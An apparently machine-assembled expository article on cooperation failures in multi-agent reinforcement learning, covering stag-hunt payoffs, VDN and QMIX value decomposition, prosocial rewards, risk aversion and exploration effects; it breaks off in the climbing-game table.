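# Cooperation failures in stag-hunt and resource-sharing games: how VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and their successors fare

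## Stag hunts, team rewards and value decomposition

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment, each coming to favour actions that have brought high rewards. When the best result needs several agents to act together, they can settle for something safe that each can do alone and never reach the better outcome. Game theorists model this situation as a stag hunt. Value decomposition is a family of learning methods for teams in which every agent receives the same reward, so none has a reason to hold back. Even so, its best-known members, VDN and QMIX, miss the better outcome in some very small games, though they do well in much larger ones.

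### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without knowing the other's choice. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching the stag takes both, and a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The story goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the payoffs below to show how learners go wrong. Each cell lists Hunter 1's reward first.

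| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare), where no hunter gains by changing action alone. A hunter who switches from stag to hare while the other hunts stag drops from 4 to 3, and one who switches from hare to stag while the other hunts hare drops from 2 to 0. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is (stag, stag), because it gives both hunters their highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is (hare, hare), the better choice when the hunters are unsure of each other.

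How sure does a hunter have to be? Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p.

- Stag pays 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average.
- Hare pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average.

Hunting stag is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. At exactly 2/3 a hunter is indifferent, so if both hunt stag with that probability, they are in a third, unstable equilibrium.

The same calculation works for any stag hunt. Write a for the reward of joint stag hunters, b for a lone stag hunter, c for a hare hunter whose partner is after the stag, and d for two hare hunters. Stag is better when

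p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

A hunter loses a − c by deserting a hunt that would have succeeded, and d − b by joining one that fails. When the second loss is larger, the threshold is above one half and hare is risk-dominant. In the table, the loss is 1 for deserting and 2 for joining a failed hunt. Raising the payoff for a joint stag from 4 to 5 would make the losses equal, and raising it to 10 would lower the threshold to 2/9, making stag risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Stag hunts are therefore hard when the stag is only moderately better than the hare, or when hunting it alone brings a large loss.

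John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined payoff dominance and risk dominance, at first held that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium; Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance. Learning agents don't reason about this choice. They start out acting roughly at random, and Albrecht and colleagues calculate that against a partner who picks each action half the time, stag earns 2.0 on average and hare 2.5. Each agent therefore shifts slightly towards hare, which lowers the expected reward of stag for the other, and this repeats until both settle on the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

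### One reward each, or one for the team

In the table above, the hunters have individual rewards. They agree on the best outcome but not on the second-best, because each would rather be the one with the hare than the one left waiting for a stag. When the hunt fails because one hunter goes for a hare, only the other hunter loses out.

A team reward is different. All agents receive the same number, whoever did what. One simple way to turn the hunt into such a game is to add the two rewards in each cell:

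| Team reward | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 8 | 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3 | 4 |

Stag now pays 3 + 5p on average and hare pays 4 − p, so stag is the better choice once p passes 1/6. Most of the risk has gone, because a deserter now bears the partner's loss too. No agent can gain from another's loss, so there is no cheating to deter and nothing to bargain over. (hare, hare) remains stable, but if a team still ends up there, the learning went wrong because the agents explored too little, judged their actions on misleading data, or used a model that could not express the payoffs.

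VDN, QMIX and most of their successors assume a team reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the usual formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own observations so far. Together these actions form the joint action, which changes the state of the environment. Each agent then receives a new observation, and all agents receive the same reward.

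### Q-learning and the size of a joint table

The methods all build on Q-learning, an algorithm for a single agent. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, α a learning rate, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket contains the difference between a target (the reward plus the best estimate for the next state) and the current estimate. Because the target includes an estimate, an error in the estimate for a late step spreads back to earlier ones.

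An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out about the others. The standard fix is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the one with the highest current estimate. Researchers usually lower epsilon as training goes on.

For environments with many states, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Two devices keep its training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps, and each update uses a random batch of them, which breaks up long runs of near-identical experience. A target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, supplies the estimates used to compute the target. In teams, replay also means that agents learn from steps recorded some time ago, when their partners explored more.

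One way to train several agents is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs Q-learning by itself and treats the others as part of the environment. Cooperation in the stag hunt fails in this set-up because an agent that keeps one number for "stag" can only record its average reward from choosing stag, over everything the partner happened to do. The environment also seems to keep changing under such an agent, because its partners are learning as well.

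Alternatively, one learner can keep a value for every joint action. In a team game with full view of the state, this learner has the same guarantee as Q-learning: with enough exploration and a suitable learning rate, it finds the best joint action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, since n agents with k actions each have kⁿ joint actions. In a foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues use as an example, each agent has six actions, so three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. The number of joint actions can slow learning even with two agents. In a small foraging task, the central learner had 36 joint actions to try in each state, while each independent learner had only six actions. The independent learners solved the task sooner, although both approaches eventually reached the best policy.

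Central learning has failed in practice for another reason. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the learner then discourages the other from exploring, because the second agent's mistakes would lower the team reward. The paper compares this to a football team with one good scorer, whose weaker teammate learns never to shoot. A central table also doesn't help agents that must act separately, on their own observations, with no one to tell them which joint action to take.

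The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the full state and every agent's observations and network. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the idea, and takes it to cover any information that helps in training but is unavailable during execution.

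### VDN: a sum of utilities

VDN, short for value-decomposition networks, was the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed for this setting. It represents the value of a joint action, the team value, as a sum with one term per agent:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's own history of observations and actions. Each term is a utility, the number an agent's network gives to one of its actions. The sum of the utilities has to predict reward, but a single utility does not predict any reward on its own.

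Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent's network turns that agent's history into one utility per action.
2. Each agent acts epsilon-greedily on its own utilities.
3. The environment returns a team reward r, and the whole step goes into a shared replay buffer.
4. For a batch of stored steps, the algorithm adds up the utilities of the actions that the agents actually took. This gives Q_tot.
5. It computes a target y = r + γ (max Q₁ + max Q₂ + … + max Qₙ), using the target networks and the next histories.
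6. It changes all the networks so as to reduce the loss, the sum over the batch of (y − Q_tot)².

No agent receives an individual reward. The error in the team value flows back through the sum into every network, and the networks learn how much of the reward to attribute to each agent's action. Step 5 saves computation because the largest possible sum is the sum of the largest terms. With five agents and six actions each, the algorithm compares 30 utilities instead of 7,776 joint values.

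Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with teams whose reward is a sum of individual rewards, for instance when each agent collects its own goals in its own part of a maze. The team's future reward is then also a sum across agents. In their tests on two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than independent or fully centralised learners. Most joint payoffs are not sums, and for those VDN learns the nearest sum it can find.

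### QMIX: a mixing network with non-negative weights

A sum is a stronger restriction than decentralised action requires. What the agents need is that their separately best actions, put together, form the best joint action according to the team value:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

This is the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. The name comes from the paper that introduced QTRAN, a later method that adds terms to the loss to pursue the same condition. IGM ties the utilities to the *learned* team value, which may not match the true payoffs. If the learned value ranks the wrong joint action first, the agents' individual choices under IGM will combine to produce that action.

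Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that IGM holds whenever the team value never falls as one agent's utility rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The argument is short. Start from any joint action and switch the agents, one at a time, to the action with their highest utility. No switch can lower the team value. So the joint action made of everyone's favourites is at least as good as the one at the start, whatever that was. (The converse needs a little more. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a mixing function which ignored agent 2 entirely would satisfy the inequality, yet agent 2's worse action would then tie for best. A strict inequality rules this out, and in practice the weights on an agent's utility do not all go to zero.)

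QMIX keeps VDN's agent networks and its epsilon-greedy behaviour, and replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network. In a version with one hidden layer the calculation is

Q_tot = w₂(s) · f( W₁(s) q + b₁(s) ) + b₂(s)

where q is the list of utilities for the chosen actions and f is an increasing function. The weights W₁ and w₂ are non-negative. A chain of non-negative weights and increasing functions can only produce an increasing result, which is how QMIX enforces monotonic mixing. The offsets b₁ and b₂ may have either sign.

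Separate networks (hypernetworks) take the state s, which is available during training, and output the mixing network's weights. An absolute value at the end keeps these weights non-negative. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would have been simpler, but then the team value could only rise or only fall with each feature of the state. Hypernetworks let the team value depend on the state in any way and restrict only how it depends on the utilities. The mixing network can weight agent 1 heavily in one state and hardly at all in another, whereas VDN weights all agents equally in every state.

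The loss has the same form as before, the sum of (y − Q_tot)² over a batch, now with

y = r + γ Q_tot(h′, s′, a′)

where a′ collects each agent's favourite action at the next step. IGM guarantees that this is the maximum, so QMIX finds it as cheaply as VDN does. After training, the mixing network and the hypernetworks are no longer needed. Each agent keeps its own utility network and takes the action with the highest number.

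### The two-step game

The paper that introduced QMIX uses a game with two agents and two steps to show what the richer mixing adds. In the first step, only agent 1's choice matters. Action A leads to State 2A and action B to State 2B. In the second step, both agents act and receive a team reward.

| Agent 1's action | State 2A, agent 2: A | State 2A, agent 2: B | State 2B, agent 2: A | State 2B, agent 2: B |
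|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is for the agents to go to State 2B and both choose B, for a reward of 8. State 2A gives a reward of 7 whatever they do.

Rashid and colleagues trained both methods for 5,000 episodes with epsilon fixed at 1, so the agents acted entirely at random and saw every joint action about equally often. Because this rules out poor exploration, any remaining error comes from what the method can represent. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward of 8 at the second step is worth 7.92 at the first.

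| Team value | Correct | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2B: A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| State 2B: A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| State 2B: B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| State 2B: B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| State 2A: best joint action | 7 | 7.02 | 7.00 |
| First step: agent 1 takes A | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step: agent 1 takes B | 7.92 | about 6.35 | 7.92 |

When all four joint actions are equally common, VDN's best additive fit by squared error gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. In State 2B, row A averages 0.5, row B averages 4.5, the columns have the same averages, and the whole table averages 2.5. The fitted values are therefore 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5 for (B, B), −1.5 for (A, A) and 2.5 for the mixed cells. The trained networks learned values close to all of these.

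VDN ranks the actions in State 2B correctly, so agents that reached it would choose B and the team would earn 8. But VDN estimates the value of that choice as 6.5, which is less than the 7 available in State 2A. It therefore sends the team to State 2A at the first step and earns 7, while QMIX earns 8. More data would not help, because no sum of two utilities fits State 2B's payoff table.

The same paper also tests stripped-down versions of QMIX and VDN. A version that kept the non-linear mixing but ignored the state valued (B, B) at 8.02. Two versions that used the state but combined the utilities only through a weighted or unweighted sum stayed at 6.58 and 6.40. In this game, the gain comes from the non-linear mixing, and knowledge of the state adds nothing.

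Albrecht and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar two-step game, where the agents choose between two payoff tables. One table's payoffs are an exact sum of per-agent terms and reach at most 9, while the other pays 10 for a single joint action and 0 otherwise. VDN estimated the 10 at about 7.6 and so chose the table worth 9, whereas QMIX chose the one worth 10. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect also appears with random payoffs. They drew tables for two to four agents with two to four actions each, always with a best payoff of 10, and QMIX estimated that payoff much more accurately than VDN. Errors in this estimate do the most damage because only the best value passes back to earlier steps.

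### Non-monotonic payoffs and relative overgeneralization

State 2B suits QMIX because B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does. If the payoff when both choose A were 2 instead of 0, the best reply to A would be A, while the best reply to B would still be B. A payoff is non-monotonic when, as here, the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what the others do at the same step. QMIX cannot represent such a payoff table exactly because it gives each agent one utility per action, and therefore one ranking, which monotonic mixing cannot reverse whatever the partner does.

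QMIX can still choose the best joint action when it cannot represent every payoff exactly. Rashid and colleagues use this same table (2 and 1 in the top row, 1 and 8 in the bottom) and report that QMIX chooses (B, B) and estimates its value correctly. The nearest monotonic fit keeps the 8 and replaces the other three payoffs with their average, 4/3, so the only errors are in the values of joint actions that are worse for the team.

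Things go wrong when a payoff of this kind meets a second problem. Relative overgeneralization means preferring a safe action because it pays better on average over the partners' actions, although another action belongs to the best joint action. The team version of the stag hunt, with its rewards of 8, 3 and 4, shows both notions at once:

| How often the partner hunts stag | Average reward for stag | Average reward for hare |
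|---|---|---|
| Always | 8 | 3 |
| Half the time | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| One time in ten | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never | 3 | 4 |

The ranking of stag and hare reverses between the top and bottom rows, so the payoff is non-monotonic. Relative overgeneralization starts in the third row, where hare has the higher average payoff even though stag is part of the best joint action.

The third row describes an ordinary situation in training. A partner that currently favours hare and explores with epsilon at 0.2 acts randomly one time in five, and half of those actions are stag, so it hunts stag one time in ten. An agent that chooses by average reward will stay with hare against such a partner, and the partner will stay with hare for the same reason. Stag has the higher average in this game only if the partner hunts it more than 1/6 of the time, which would take an epsilon above 1/3. VDN can make the same error because,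 when the data cover all joint actions evenly, its best-fitting sum ranks an agent's actions by their row averages, as the two-step game showed. QMIX can combine the agents' values nonlinearly, but it still has to give each agent a single ranking of its actions, whatever the other agents do.

A team that starts from random play does find the stag in this game, because a random partner hunts it half the time and stag then has the better average reward. The same holds in every two-action hunt for two hunters with one shared reward, as long as the reward for a mismatch doesn't depend on which hunter fails to join. Both actions then have the same mismatch reward, so the one with the larger prize has the higher average. With symmetric mismatches like these, relative overgeneralization from a random start requires more actions or more hunters. With a third action, a random partner hunts stag only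 a third of the time, and a heavy penalty for acting alone can then outweigh the prize. The odds shrink faster with more hunters. If four must all join, the other three do so by chance one time in eight when each has two actions.

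## Stag hunts in which each agent has its own reward

With individual rewards, learners that start out acting at random can fail to cooperate even in a game with two hunters and two actions. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, so it is better than hunting hare only when p is above 3/4. Against a partner who picks at random, stag yields an average of 2, which is less than the 3 from hare.

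### How doubt about a partner confirms itself

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain the drift to the safe outcome with a simple model of beliefs. Each hunter starts with an estimate of how likely its partner is to hunt stag and takes the action that has the higher expected reward under that estimate. After seeing what the partner did, it updates the estimate.

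Suppose both estimates start at 0.7 in the example above. Stag is then worth 2.8 and hare 3, so both hunters take a hare, even though each was fairly confident in the other. This confirms each hunter's doubt about the other and lowers both estimates, so hare looks even better in the next round.

If both estimates start above 3/4, the same process leads to the stag. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on which estimate crosses the threshold first. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. If the two starting estimates are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both lie above 3/4 with probability 1/16 and both lie below it with probability 9/16. In the remaining 6/16 of cases, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

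If a lone stag hunter lost 10 instead of getting 0, the threshold would rise from 3/4 to 13/14, so a one-in-ten chance of being left alone would make hare the better choice.

The outcome depends on the learning method as well as the payoffs. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) compares several methods on the textbook hunt, with the payoff for a shared stag raised from 4 to 5 and the others kept at 3, 2 and 0, which puts the threshold at exactly 1/2. With three of the methods, both players ended up hunting stag at least 90% of the time in all 30 runs, while the other methods reached that level only in some runs.

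### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy is to change what an agent learns from. A prosocial agent receives a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 1/2 it weighs both rewards equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own. With a and b again standing for the rewards of a joint and a lone stag hunter, and c and d for those of a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag or hare, an agent with prosociality α does better with stag when

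p > [(d − b) − α(c − b)] / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

In the example (a = 4, b = 0, c = d = 3), the right-hand side is 3(1 − α)/4. A selfish agent (α = 0) needs a probability of 3/4 that its partner hunts stag, while one that weighs both rewards equally (α = 1/2) needs only 3/8.

Adding the two hunters' rewards gives the same answer. The team receives 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does and 6 if both hunt hare. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, the expected team reward is 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p for stag and 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p for hare, so stag is better when p is above 3/8. Two agents with α = 1/2 each learn from half of this team reward, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as the full reward.

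The threshold is now below one half, as in any two-player stag hunt with summed rewards, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. A team reward therefore removes part of the problem before value decomposition is applied.

A designer often controls only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's α enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. Once one agent's α reaches (d − b)/(c − b), stag is at least as good for that agent as the alternative, whatever the partner does, and the partner's best reply is then also stag. This threshold can be high; in the example it is 1, which means the agent gives no weight to its own reward. The proof extends to symmetric games with more actions if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt.

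Below that level, one prosocial agent helps but does not guarantee cooperation. Suppose both estimates start at 1/2 in the example and only the first agent is prosocial, with α = 1/2. It hunts stag because 1/2 is above its threshold of 3/8, while its selfish partner, whose threshold is 3/4, hunts hare. The first agent's estimate then falls and its partner's rises. If both estimates change at the same speed, the prosocial agent switches to hare before its partner switches to stag, because its estimate starts half as far from its threshold.

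Peysakhovich and Lerer began their experiments with an easier matrix game, which gave each agent 2 for a shared stag and 1 for a hare, and varied the payoff for hunting stag alone. The agents learned with a policy-gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that brought high rewards. Selfish pairs often failed to settle on the stag, and they failed more often as the payoff for hunting it alone fell. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both so.

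The benefit was less reliable with five players. In one version, each agent played the same action against all its neighbours on a network. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag. On a fully connected network, a single agent had little influence.

Prosociality failed in a "weak-link" game, even when all five agents were prosocial and the rewards for success were high. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Everyone gains equally when the lowest effort rises, so prosociality doesn't increase the benefit an agent sees and only reduces the penalty for its own effort. If an agent gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the penalty for one more unit of effort falls from 1 to 0.6. This reduction is too small to make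 up for how rarely the group succeeds during exploration. Going from effort 4 to 5 raises the lowest effort only if all four others choose 5, which happens once in 1,296 rounds when they choose at random. A would have to exceed about 780 for that last unit to be worthwhile against such partners.

### Hunts that take many steps

In a matrix game, "stag" is a single action, but on a grid two agents have to learn a sequence of moves and arrive together. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested four two-player stag hunts, three on a 5 × 5 grid and one based on the Atari game Pong.

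| Game | Safe choice | Risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Collect plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each; an agent that does so alone loses points |
| Harvest | Pick a young plant for 1 point | Leave it to mature, when picking it gives both agents 2 points |
| Escalation | Leave the marked path early | Keep stepping onto it together for 1 point each per step; when one agent stops, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak |
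| Escalation Pong | Let the ball pass early | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit; when one agent misses, the other pays a penalty that grows with the rally |

All four games have a safe strategy and a better one that depends on the partner, though only the first resembles the original stag-hunt story. Harvest is closer to a common-pool resource game, where agents do badly by taking too much too soon. In every game, the two agents started with random behaviour and learned by playing each other. Neither, one or both of them were prosocial (α = 1/2). The grid games ran for 200,000 to 500,000 episodes.

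Agents coordinated less when the penalty for a failed attempt was higher, and more when they had prosocial rewards. Prosocial rewards helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest. One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest, because randomly moving agents often come across mature plants, and an agent whose partner waits can easily learn to wait too.

A single prosocial agent made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. The stag moves towards the nearest agent and tends to meet it while the other agent is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had a reason to keep its partner from meeting the stag alone. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt even with moderate penalties, because they rarely stepped on it at the same time.

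Prosociality also has drawbacks. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in games that aren't stag hunts. Rewards that depend on the partner's luck are noisier, which can slow learning. And if the partner never adapts, the prosocial agent gives up the safe reward and gets nothing in return.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, built on the same grid game to test how the environment affects which equilibrium agents learn. They kept the grid at 5 × 5 and the payoffs constant: 25 each for a shared stag, 2 for a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward, so each had one chance to hunt or forage. Three things varied, which gave eight versions:

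- The agents started in fixed corners or in random places.
- The stag started in the centre or in a random place.
- The stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random.

Each agent learned separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far behaviour can change in one update. In five versions the agents learned to hunt much of the time. In the other three they almost always foraged, earning a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. The stag moved randomly in all three of these versions, but in only one of the other five.

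With these payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is mutual hunting, not mutual foraging as Yasir and colleagues say. Hunting stag is the better choice when the partner hunts it with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. They also measured what trained hunters and trained foragers earned against each other in the three failed versions. Those averages put the threshold between about 10% and 19%, so hunting is a good choice there too for agents that already know how to hunt.

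The main difficulty seems to be learning to catch the stag at all. Two untrained agents must reach the moving stag's cell at the same time before either receives the large reward, while they can collect 2 points from a plant at any time. Catching the stag is easier when it follows one of the agents.

A further experiment supports this reading. Yasir and colleagues first trained agents with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for each step, so only hunting was rewarded. When they restored the original rewards, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more reward than foragers. Training the original agents for 12 times as long, with a search over learning settings, did not help.

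They also gave both agents' observations to a single PPO controller, which chose both actions and learned from the combined reward. This set-up removes any conflict of interest and any need for one agent to guess what the other will do. The controller still did badly in the same three versions, and in the easier ones its results varied more from run to run than those of separate learners.

### Risk aversion in a 2026 stag hunt

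Learners can also avoid the stag because they are risk-averse. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a true stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. Hares lie near the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent picks up a stag or a hare, and the agents then meet to receive their payoffs. Each gets 4 if both have stags and 2 if both have hares. If they differ, the agent with the stag gets 0 and the agent with the hare gets 2.

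For these payoffs the threshold is 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in the bare matrix. Risk aversion changes that. One standard way to model it, which Gonzales and colleagues describe, replaces the average reward with

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θ × reward)]

Here E is the average over the partner's possible actions and θ is the strength of risk aversion. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. Hare still has a value of 2, since its reward is certain, while stag loses value because it may bring 0. The two values are equal at a threshold of 1/(1 + e^(−2θ)), which is 1/2 for an agent indifferent to risk and about 0.88 at θ = 1.

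The learning algorithm estimates both agents' values for each joint action, then calculates an equilibrium between risk-averse players who sometimes choose imperfectly. In the experiments, a lower risk parameter τ means more risk aversion. With τ at 0.5 or above, agents learned to hunt stag and earned team returns near 60 per episode. With τ at 0.05 or below, they settled on hares and earned about 20. Each setting had one training run, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact numbers.

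The hare hunters did have an advantage when their partner was unreliable. Gonzales and colleagues made the partner repeat a fixed action some of the time, regardless of what it had learned. As this became more frequent, the stag hunters lost much of their return, while the hare hunters lost little. A cautious agent may therefore be the better choice with an unreliable partner, even though it misses the larger reward from hunting stag with a reliable one.

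Risk aversion matters in stag hunts because the better outcome is also riskier. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) examines large populations playing games without this trade-off, where one equilibrium has both the best payoff and the best protection against a bad outcome. The populations select that equilibrium in the long run whatever their attitudes to risk.

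### Slow learners that make mistakes

Fast learning can hurt coordination even when the payoffs favour the stag. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates a repeated two-player stag hunt in which the players don't know the payoffs. In the main experiments, a shared stag pays each player four times as much as a hare, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare pays the same whatever the partner does. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice when the partner does so more than a quarter of the time, and both players start by hunting it half the time.

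Even so, the fastest learners ended up hunting stag in only about half of the 1,000 simulated runs. After each round, a player raises the probability of the action it has just taken, in proportion to the average reward per round that this action has brought so far. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, scales the change:

- With a learning rate of 1, a shared stag in the first round raises both players' probability of choosing stag from 0.5 to 1, which settles the matter at once. But this happens by chance only one time in four. A hare raises the probability of hare from 0.5 to 0.625, and further hares reinforce it.
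- With a learning rate of 0.1, a shared stag raises the probability of stag only to 0.55, and a hare raises that of hare to about 0.51. Neither player commits before it has sampled many rounds, so the larger reward has time to show.

Stag hunting rose to about 90% when both players learned at the slow rate, and even one slow learner in a pair helped. Fast learners that took the opposite of their intended action 20–30% of the time also found the stag more often than those that made no mistakes, but the benefit disappeared at high error rates. Slow learning widened the range of useful error rates to between 0 and about 50%.

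These mistakes resemble epsilon-greedy exploration. With two actions, a random choice picks the other action half the time, so an error rate of 20–30% corresponds to an epsilon of roughly 0.4–0.6. That is a lot of exploration to keep up throughout training, and the payoffs make the hunt an easy one. In the hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, slower learning from a random start would follow the average rewards more closely, which favour the hare.

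The same work reports an experiment with 45 pairs of people and the same ratio of payoffs. Both players chose stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, both chose hare in 27%, and they made different choices in the rest. Unlike the simulated learners, the people could watch each other move before committing, so the similar success rates don't show that people learn in the same way.

### A shared network in a prisoner's dilemma

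Multi-agent implementations, including those of VDN and QMIX, often have all agents share one network to save data and computation. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that cooperation collapsed among agents sharing a network as exploration increased. Their game was a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt. Two cooperators each get 1 and two defectors each get 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round.

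Each of 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid played its four neighbours and received its own average payoff. All agents used one Q-learning network, whose input was the last action of the agent and of each neighbour. Cooperation was high when exploration was low, even though defecting gave a higher payoff, and it fell steadily as exploration or D increased. Training was stable, but the network's values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal.

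Weng and Lee argue that cooperation falls as exploration increases because the same input means different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may reflect a settled habit or random exploration, and the input doesn't distinguish the two. When they added both the current level of exploration and the progress of training to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to strong exploration, but much lower overall.

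This ambiguity could also affect a shared network in a stag hunt. The collapse is harder to generalize to stag hunts, because selfish agents that learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma have found their best reply, whereas two agents that settle for hares have missed an outcome both would prefer.

### What changes when the rewards are added

VDN and QMIX need a team reward, and none of these studies trained them. Running them on the same games would require combining the individual rewards, which changes the game. The table shows how likely a partner must be to cooperate before stag (or cooperating) has the higher expected reward, both before and after adding the two players' rewards.

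| Game | Own rewards | Summed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example (4, 3, 0) | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| *Governing Strategic Dynamics* | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Gonzales and colleagues, payoff matrix only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Yasir and colleagues, payoff matrix only | 3/26 | 3/52 |
| Weng and Lee, one pair of neighbours | Defecting always pays more | Cooperating always pays more |

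Once the agents' rewards are summed, hunting the stag has the higher expected reward against a random partner in every stag hunt in the table, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. If VDN reached the better outcome in one of these summed games, the change in reward might be the only reason. The failures of selfish learners also don't show whether a sum of utilities or monotonic mixing would miss the best joint action.

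The closest evidence comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer's pairs of prosocial agents and Yasir and colleagues' central controller. Both learned from combined rewards but still had trouble when random play rarely brought both agents to the stag together. VDN and QMIX also explore by random actions, so they will probably have the same trouble, though neither experiment used value decomposition. Testing the decomposition itself requires a game that is still hard when all agents share one reward.

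## A three-action game with a penalty for acting alone: VDN and QMIX

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a game that is hard even though both agents receive the same reward. Each agent has three actions, and each cell shows this shared reward.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

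This is a stag hunt in which A is the stag, and B and C are two equally good hares. If both agents choose A, the team gets 8, and if only one does, the team loses 12. If neither chooses A, the team gets 0. Each of these zero-payoff outcomes is stable, because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the team's payoff to −12. The payoff is non-monotonic, since A is the best reply to A but the worst reply to B or C.

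Although B and C are interchangeable, whether a team using VDN finds the best joint action depends on whether the game includes the second hare.

### The climbing and penalty games

Games of this type go back to Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They studied two team games with three actions per agent. In the climbing game, the best joint action sits next to a large penalty:

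| Climbing game | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
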